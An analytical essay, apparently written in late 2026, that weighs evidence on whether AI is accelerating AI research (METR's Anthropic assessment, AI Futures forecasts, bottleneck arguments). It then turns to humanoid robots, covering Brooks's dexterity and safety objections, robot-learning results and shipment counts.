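AI's abilities would improve faster if AI did more of the research that produces better AI. The forecasts that predict human-level AI soonest depend on this. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research would produce, in months, progress that would take many years at the current rate. Specialists disagree about how significant AI's growing role in research is. Some observers see the first signs of fully automated research, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre.

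The argument for acceleration describes a loop, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop can exist without causing runaway growth. If each improvement leads to another one 70% as large, the improvements will shrink towards zero and add up to about 3.3 times the first one. If each is 120% as large as the one before, they will keep growing until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, stops them. Evidence that AI speeds up research today shows that the loop has begun, but much more evidence is needed to tell which of these two cases we are in.

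### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project has built a computer model of this loop. The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding at a leading company, and later more of the judgement about which experiments are worth running ("research taste"). Both changes speed up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute further. The other main inputs are growth in the company's research staff and computing power.

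The modellers have to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, which nobody can observe directly. At first they chose a time horizon for such a system and used METR's trend to work out the effective compute. In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They added two other methods. One is based on AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, is based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

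A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. If *U* is the uplift today, *A* is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and the excess over 1 doubles every *D* months, then

months = *D* × log₂((*A* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Other plausible inputs give quite different dates:

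| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Target uplift | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The target of 32 is the full model's median. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys in which Anthropic employees reported that their coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, after a correction for one unusually strong model.

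The three forecasters weighted the methods differently, and their median dates for the automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. The results varied less between methods than between forecasters, which suggests that the forecasters' judgement about the inputs mattered more than the choice of method.

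### How much faster people work with AI

Researchers have found it hard to measure how much AI speeds up work today, even though this should be the easiest of these inputs to measure. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial, which its researcher Joel Becker discusses in a talk published by AI Engineer. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

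The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, because it used early-2025 models and programmers who hardly needed help with their own code. METR's February 2026 update found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average productivity uplift of about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how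 it framed the questions.

Even when people accurately report how much AI speeds up their work, the figure may exaggerate the benefit. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because people with AI often do extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth their time. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is working ten times faster, but the nine extra charts may add no useful information.

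Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers' output more than doubled under any standard economic model. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI may write longer programs than people would. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

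### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November assessment, METR tried to measure how fast the models themselves were improving, which is what forecasters need to know. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees, examined internal data and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

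Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

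That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that other assumptions about the test tasks' difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

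Unreleased models strengthen the case that the change is lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models released to Anthropic's staff since Mythos do not fit the view that the company made one large jump with Mythos and then continued at the old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue for that view.

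METR's estimate of what caused the acceleration is much less secure than its estimate of the speed. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

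Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redactions. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered, but it concedes that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

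Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had passed a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for accelerated research.

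Outsiders should give less weight to the 80% figure in particular, because the reasons for it are almost entirely redacted. Some public evidence supports the doubling, but only for tasks with clear answers and at one company.

### How the assessment moved the forecasts

METR estimates that the pace has doubled and that 80% of the change is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, because applying the 80% on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3, which by the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4, so AI's effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

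A speed-up of 1.7 times by November was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It was also a severe failure for the August version of the model, in which the probability of so large an effect by then was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs.

The group responded by extrapolating several measures to the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
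| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

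In the last method, the group ran its existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of these runs reached the superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

This filtering is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, but it treats an uncertain estimate as fact. When a result is very unlikely under a model, the result may be wrong, or the model may have an error that choosing among its own runs cannot fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error and reached no strong conclusion. Most of the other methods use data from Anthropic, so they provide less independent confirmation than the same number of methods with separate data would. However, most of them assume no further acceleration from automation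 and still give dates in 2027 or 2028, so an early date does not require the strongest version of the feedback loop.

### The evidence from Google DeepMind

Google, a second leading company, reported something quite different a few weeks earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that although AI wrote most of the company's production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind credited the strong results of its newest model to more computing power and organisational investment.

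Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which reported the interview on 29 November, uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true under a definition that broad, because AI can save engineers a great deal of work, and the laboratory can release models more often, without a measurable change in how fast capability grows. The company's position may also have changed between the two statements. However, a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a technical report, and executives have good commercial reasons to say that their AI is improving itself.

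The results for Anthropic and Google DeepMind may differ because Anthropic uses AI more effectively, because Google DeepMind's research depends more on computing power, or because one of the measurements is wrong. Until other companies allow similar outside assessments, the doubling at Anthropic is poor evidence about the industry's pace. But a forecast that the first superhuman AI researcher will appear soon could be right even if only one company is accelerating.

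### The bottleneck argument

Speeding up most of a process can speed up the whole by much less, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, the work takes 8% + 20% = 28% of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, the work could go only five times faster.

Experiments are often the slow part of AI research. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of thinking and programming and two weeks of running tests on a large cluster of chips. If AI made the thinking and programming ten times faster, they would take four working days, but the tests would still take two weeks. If the tests had taken five of the original ten weeks, the same AI would make the whole project only 1.8 times faster. Faster researchers would also want to run more tests, so the queue for the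 chips would grow.

Researchers can partly work around this limit. If labour is cheap, a company can check its code more thoroughly before an expensive run, design smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. How much AI speeds up its own development therefore depends partly on how well extra labour can substitute for extra computing power.

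Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power matter equally to the discovery of better algorithms. In this model, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling that speed takes four times as much labour. Progress also comes from larger training runs. If these keep growing at their old pace, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas, and new ones take more work to find.

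Anthropic's staff said in informal polls in October that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weak support for either number, because METR treats the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra says the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

The same observations are consistent with very different forecasts. Suppose that labour really is 12 times faster and that algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. Under Amdahl's law, about 35% of the original research time must be impossible to speed up, so algorithms could never improve more than about 2.9 times as fast as they originally did, however good the AI became. Under Cotra's square-root rule, a further tenfold increase in labour would multiply the current rate of improvement by about 3.2, to roughly eight times the original. It is hard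 to tell from present data which is right, because the two predictions diverge only as labour grows further.

Davidson thinks METR's finding rules out the strictest view, that faster labour makes hardly any difference unless computing power also grows faster. Progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. But he considers it quite possible that computing power will become a bottleneck a little later, which is the version of the argument he always found most plausible. Some algorithms may also be discoverable only in very large training runs, in which case a fixed stock of chips would slow the search.

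*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence against the objection, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A year is long enough to develop the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect, but METR's finding provides little evidence about whether the loop could then continue through many further rounds of improvement.

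### Erdil's slower course

Erdil, one of the best-known defenders of the bottleneck argument, set out much of his reasoning in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay that Epoch AI published in April 2025. In the past, research staff and computing power grew together, so we can't tell from past progress how fast algorithms would improve if only the staff grew. Erdil thinks that the two complement each other, and that a huge number of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon be unable to run enough experiments. He also expects that AI will need several more abilities, such as carrying out long projects reliably, before it can replace people at most work, and that developing these abilities will take much more computing power.

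Events since then have weakened the second half of this case more than the first. AI has acquired some of the missing abilities faster than most people expected, and METR's assessment suggests that extra labour has been useful so far. Erdil's uncertainty about the effect of far more labour is harder to resolve, because no company has tried it. His estimate of a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 came three weeks after METR published its assessment, so it is not simply out of date.

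Patel's summary of the conversation shows how much depends on this question. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects very capable but still incomplete systems that year. Davidson, whose position lies between theirs, moved strongly towards expecting AI research to be automated early, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. At that pace, 15 years of ordinary progress would take five to seven and a half, so a forecaster who rejects continued acceleration could still have to move a date in the 2040s into the 2030s.

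### Brooks and the unchanged world

Brooks raised a different objection in his 2017 essay, that people imagine "Hollywood scenarios" in which the world is unchanged except for one new invention. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, for example, a man has a walking, talking robot to serve his breakfast but still reads a printed newspaper. Brooks argued that superintelligence would not take people by surprise in an otherwise unchanged world, because they would have lived with many less capable machines first and adapted both the machines and their surroundings.

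The objection works well against stories in which an AI improves itself in secret and nobody has prepared. The world had already begun to react by late 2026. Lifland and colleagues published their new dates together with a call to pause or slow the most advanced development. If governments or companies slow it, the superhuman AI researcher could arrive years later than predicted even if their forecasting model was right about the technology.

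Brooks's argument is weaker if the change happens quickly inside a company. Anthropic's staff use models that the public has never seen, and outsiders did not learn that progress there had probably doubled until about a year after the acceleration began. Institutions that need several years to agree on a rule would have little time to adapt if each generation of AI took a few months. His objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt detailed stories about what superintelligence would do to society than to expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive later.

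## Robots and physical work

The forecasts with the earliest dates are about mental work, which AI can do on computers that already exist. A forecast that machines will soon do all human work also depends on robots that can handle objects, move safely among people and cost less than the workers they would replace. Robots have improved quickly in the past few years, but at the end of 2026 they are much further from human ability than software is.

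### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people find it hard even when the problem is simple. If this is right, how hard we find a task is a poor guide to how complicated it is.

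Another explanation is that people cannot say how they use their senses and muscles. A chess player can give reasons for a move, and a programmer can turn those reasons into rules, but nobody can explain how they find a shirt's collar by feel. This mattered more when programmers wrote the rules by hand than it does now that machines learn from examples. A shortage of examples may be the bigger problem today. Language models can learn from the trillions of words people have written, but there is almost no record of what people's hands felt while they worked. Mistakes are also harder to undo in the physical world. A robot that breaks a glass needs another one before it can try again, while an AI can discard a failed proof and start over.

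If evolution is the main reason some skills are hard for machines, every ancient skill should be hard for them, whereas if the main reason is a lack of data, a skill could become easy soon after someone collects enough examples. The history of computer vision fits the data explanation better. Recognising objects is an ancient skill that takes people no effort, but machines became good at it in the 2010s, when researchers trained large networks on millions of labelled photographs.

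Narayanan has objected that the paradox may also reflect which tasks people choose to discuss. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling day from night, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely find these tasks interesting, and once they are left out, the only tasks remaining are easy for one and hard for the other. The paradox still describes 2026 accurately, since AI can prove famous theorems while no robot has the dexterity of a six-year-old. But it is doubtful as a general law, and forecasters cannot use it to predict how long the gap will last.

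### Why Brooks thinks today's humanoids won't learn dexterity

A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape. Its selling point is that it could take over existing manual jobs without a redesign of the workplace, but it would need hands nearly as good as a person's to do so. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks called the belief that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

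Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, and a company he founded sold thousands of them to factories. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He complains that investors ask why he bothers when humanoids will soon take most human jobs.

His argument starts with touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. She could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

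Most robot hands have nothing comparable. The most common design, a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, dates from the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

When Brooks (2025) wrote *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, the American companies Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoid robots largely on video of people doing chores. Video shows where hands go but not how hard they press. Someone holding an egg looks much the same on film whether the grip is gentle or about to crack the shell. Brooks describes this approach as the usual mistake of newcomers, who think robotics is about specifying motions. A roboticist has to decide what forces to apply and when, and the motions follow from those forces.

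Many companies instead use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records every movement. Brooks endorses his colleague Benjie Holson's list of the method's weaknesses. The operator feels no force at the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses that this limits precision to one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, which is why so many demonstrations feature them.

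Speech recognition, image recognition and language all improved enormously when researchers stopped relying on expert rules and let networks learn from huge amounts of data, but Brooks argues that engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, an arrangement modelled on the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models begin by dividing text into common pieces of words. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

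Brooks also thinks most projects teach robots the wrong thing. They train a policy, which is a rule that maps current sensor readings to the robot's immediate action. People often seem to follow a plan, such as finding a match, turning it round and striking it, and use touch to adjust each step. A dexterous robot would have to learn both how to make such plans and how to adjust them using touch.

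In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks concedes that one of his arguments, that learning might not be the right approach at all, "may not hold up". He remains confident, at least for the next ten years, in his arguments that robots are being trained on the wrong data and are learning the wrong thing. He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" after 2036, though it may improve markedly before then. Robots could therefore become very useful without proving him wrong.

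Brooks's argument is hardest to reconcile with the success of language models. Many researchers had expected that a machine would need experience of the world to use language well, and he admits that language models astonished him. Perhaps a network could similarly learn to infer forces from enough video, for example from how far a sponge compresses. However, a language model learns from text and produces text, while a robot trained on video has to produce forces, which the video does not contain. The woman in Johansson's laboratory did eventually light the match, so a lack of touch may make robots slower and less reliable at many tasks without making those tasks impossible. It would be a greater handicap in tasks that people do by feel, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag.

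### Why bigger robots fall harder

Brooks's other objection is that walking humanoids are dangerous to stand near. Human legs are springy, and tendons store energy from one step for use in the next. Most humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors, which add a burst of energy whenever the robot starts to tip. The legs pass that energy into the ground if the robot recovers, but if it falls, its heavy metal legs can swing freely and hit anyone nearby.

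The danger a humanoid robot poses grows much faster than its height. A robot that is twice as large in every direction has 2³ = 8 times the volume and so about eight times the mass. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so a leg moving at the same speed carries about eight times as much energy, or about 3.4 times as much if the robot is only 50% larger. When a robot topples over, the energy released is its mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass falls. Doubling the robot's size doubles that height too, so the fall releases about 16 times as much energy. Feeling safe beside the half-size humanoids at trade shows is therefore little evidence that full-size ones are safe. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size robot that is walking.

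Many manufacturers now make lighter robots, but a light robot cannot hold up an old person getting out of bed, and elder care is one of the main reasons people give for wanting humanoids. The usual emergency stop button also works badly on a balancing robot, because cutting the power can make it fall on someone.

A company can avoid much of the problem by giving the robot wheels and a heavy base, or by keeping it behind a barrier, which is reasonable in a warehouse but no use in a home. A commenter who identified as an employee of Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, told Brooks that barriers were already standard in robotics. The commenter's conservative estimate was that a robot could safely leave its enclosure in industrial settings within 24 months, or by about September 2027.

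### The case for robot learning

People who expect capable robots soon think the field has only recently had substantial funding and data. They place most of their hopes in vision-language-action models. To build one, developers take a network already trained on images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations to predict how a robot's arms should move next, given camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". Because the network can already recognize cups and sinks, it needs fewer demonstrations of each task and can cope better with unfamiliar objects.

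In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence tested whether a model called π0.5 could control robots in unfamiliar homes. It trained the model on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, as well as data from other robots and the web. The robots then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, without teleoperation, although they often made mistakes. The model did better in new homes as the company added more homes to the training data. After about 100 homes, it did almost as well as a model trained in the test home. This is good evidence that varied data can produce some general ability, at least for tasks that a simple gripper can do.

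When a robot trained by imitation makes a small error, it ends up in a position no demonstrator was ever in, where it is likely to make a larger error. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported on a successor, π*0.6, that also learned from its own attempts and from people who stepped in to correct it. On some of the hardest tasks, this extra training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

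Robots can also gain experience in simulation. A developer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, let them fall over millions of times, and vary the friction, weights and motor strength so that the real world looks like one more variation. This has worked very well for walking, balance and acrobatics. It has been harder for hands, because soft materials and the exact way fingers stick and slip are hard to simulate. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The hand completed easier scrambles 60% of the time and the hardest ones 20%. The result was impressive, but few factories would accept a robot that failed that often.

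Companies are also collecting much more data. Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* reports that Sunday Robotics had distributed more than 1,000 gloves for recording hand movements to over 500 households, and that Figure had arranged with the property company Brookfield to collect first-person video from 100,000 homes. Some developers have begun to add touch sensing. According to van Hooijdonk, the hand sensors in Figure's latest robot can detect a pressure of three grams. If touch is essential, this suggests that Brooks was right about what was missing but that companies may supply it sooner than he expects.

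Hardware is becoming cheaper too. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Brooks agrees that robotics benefits from cheap cameras, motors and batteries developed for smartphones and electric scooters. At these prices, a robot could be slow and still worth buying. One that works half as fast as a person for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in ten hours. When a reader made this point, Brooks replied that he was not arguing about speed, because he doubts that current methods can learn the tasks at all.

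The best recent results come mostly from the developers themselves:

| Robot or model | Task and setting | Success and speed | Was a person controlling it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π*0.6, November 2025 | Making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry, including in a new home | Over 90% success on most tasks; one coffee-making run lasted 13 hours | No, but people corrected it during training |
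| Figure 02, 2025 | Loading metal parts at one station in a BMW factory | More than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds | No, according to Figure |
| Figure's Helix 02, January 2026 | Unloading and reloading a dishwasher | One continuous run of about four minutes | No, according to Figure |
| Galbot S1, March 2026 | Work on a production line of the battery maker CATL | Passed the customer's acceptance check; no rates given | Not stated |
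| AgiBot's Genie G2, 2026 | Work on electronics and car-parts production lines | In production use; no rates given | Not stated |

The factory results are more reliable but involve the same few movements in the same place. The household results show more generality, but a video of one success does not show how many attempts failed. Even 90% success would be poor in most jobs, since someone unloading 40 dishes a day at that rate would have an accident with about four of them. Brooks's rule of thumb is that a robot technology takes at least ten years after its first laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time at low cost, and ten more years for each additional nine (99.99%, then 99.999%). He bases the rule on long experience of selling robots, although most of it predates robots that could learn from large datasets.

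No result in the table comes close to meeting the test proposed by Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. In *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near ‘ChatGPT Moment’*, Jungco (2026) reports that Wang expects the industry's breakthrough to come when a robot can enter an unfamiliar home, take a simple spoken or written command and complete most tasks, and that he thinks this is near. According to a headline the next day in Fortune's *Home robots* pages, the head of a company known for backflipping robots said the "ChatGPT moment" was still years away.

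### How many humanoids are at work

Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that has collected robot statistics for three decades, began counting humanoids only in 2026. It found that 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). That count includes only robots that operate autonomously and excludes consumer and military robots. The research firm Omdia estimated total shipments of 13,000 in 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026).

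*Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) puts global shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites higher counts from two market research firms, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint and nearly 25,000 from IDC. A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone and said the industry had moved from small trials to routine use (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026), on a state-run website, gives the same figure but more cautiously describes the robots as working on "trial factory lines". The committee represents the industry, and its count is so far above the other three that it probably uses a broader definition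 or includes robots not yet installed.

Most of these machines do not do the work people have in mind when they predict that robots will replace workers. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts entertainment, performance, research and data collection at more than 60% of shipments. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, adds that guiding visitors and retail made up about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%. The manufacturing and logistics shares imply that about 4,000 humanoids were shipped to factories and warehouses in six months. TechNode reports that over 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial uses, which may be consistent with Counterpoint's figures if TechNode counts paid performances as commercial.

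Shipped robots are not necessarily productive. Susanne Bieller, the robotics federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that used them to generate training data. She said carmakers, among the first customers, were still testing humanoids in small numbers, usually fewer than ten and always fewer than a hundred. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Milestone Tracker (2026)* reports that Elon Musk told investors early this year that Tesla's roughly 1,000 Optimus robots were not doing useful work and existed for learning. A manufacturer has no reason to understate its success, so that admission is more convincing than most company claims about robots.

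There is little public evidence about how productive humanoids are compared with people. UBTech, a listed Chinese manufacturer whose customers are mostly carmakers and electronics companies, told the *Financial Times* in January that its latest model was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTech nevertheless raised this year's shipment target for its factory robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, according to Yang. Customers may be buying the robots to gain experience or because they expect them to do more later.

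Conventional robots are far more common than humanoids. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that more than five million industrial robots are in use. Customers installed about 542,000 of them in 2024, 77 times the number of humanoids in the federation's count for 2025. These machines already do a lot of physical work without human-like hands because engineers arrange the factory around them.

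Household robots are still commonly teleoperated. Brooks wrote in January that people were teleoperating the humanoids in every in-person demonstration of handling objects, and that the companies' plans for customers' homes all relied on remote operators too. 1X has taken orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, with deliveries expected in late 2026. Fortune wrote in a headline that a household humanoid at that price "still needs help". A teleoperated robot may be useful to its owner, but a person somewhere else is still doing the work.

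### One in ten American homes by 2030

Brooks cites an unnamed chief executive of a humanoid company as saying that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030. The United States has about 134 million households, so this means roughly 13.4 million robots.

Counterpoint's data provide the best starting figure. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that it had counted more than 38,000 shipments by the end of September. Counterpoint also expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, which it describes as growth of 210%, so its figure for 2025 must be about 16,000. Together these make about 54,000 humanoids worldwide. Earlier years add very few. If *S* is the starting number, *T* the target and *n* the number of years, then

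annual growth = (*T* ÷ *S*)^(1/*n*) − 1

From the end of September 2026 to the end of 2030 is 4.25 years, and 13.4 million is about 248 times 54,000. The total would have to multiply by almost 3.7 every year. Other assumptions give similar or higher rates:

| Starting number | Target | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 54,000 worldwide | 13.4 million by the end of 2030 | about 270% |
| 54,000 worldwide | 13.4 million by the start of 2030 | about 450% |
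| 73,000 worldwide, using the Chinese committee's figure | 13.4 million by the end of 2030 | about 240% |
| 10,000 in US homes at the end of 2026 (an assumption) | 13.4 million by the end of 2030 | about 500% |
| 54,000 worldwide | 15 million by the end of 2035 | about 84% |

The first three rows understate the required growth, because they treat every humanoid in the world as if it were in an American home. The choice of count matters little, since even the highest lowers the required growth only from 270% to 240%. The last row uses a later Morgan Stanley forecast, reported by van Hooijdonk, that 10% of US households could own a humanoid by 2035.

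Brooks says that no technology, not even mobile phones or the internet, has ever spread nearly so fast. Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year, which surprised him. At that rate, 54,000 humanoids would become about 212,000 by the end of 2030, less than 2% of the target, and would not reach 13.4 million until late 2043.

A rocket is an imperfect comparison for a consumer product that factories can make by the million. The number of humanoids has also been growing faster than the forecast requires, having more than tripled in the first nine months of 2026. But tripling 16,000 is much easier than tripling four million. On the end-of-2030 path, manufacturers would have to deliver about 9.7 million robots to American homes in 2030 alone, which is 18 times the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024.

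Optimistic analysts expect far fewer humanoids than the executive does. Bank of America forecasts worldwide shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow steadily between those figures, by about 91% a year, the five-year total is about 2.4 million. Shipments are already behind even that forecast, and manufacturers would have to ship about 52,000 humanoids in the last quarter of 2026 to reach 90,000. IDC (2026) expects just over 510,000 shipments in 2030. The executive's forecast is therefore extremely unlikely, even if robots learn household work much sooner than Brooks expects.

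The prediction could appear to come true if people change what they call a humanoid. Brooks expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but with wheels, varying numbers of arms and simple grippers. This change has already begun. The robotics federation does not require humanoids to have legs, and the Galbot S1 in CATL's factory has two arms on a wheeled base.

### What human-level AI would and wouldn't solve

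Human-level AI in software would remove some of these obstacles. It could write better simulators, find learning methods that need fewer demonstrations and help engineers design robot hands. It could also replace the remote operator. A robot that does a chore well under teleoperation has an adequate body for it and lacks only a good enough controller.

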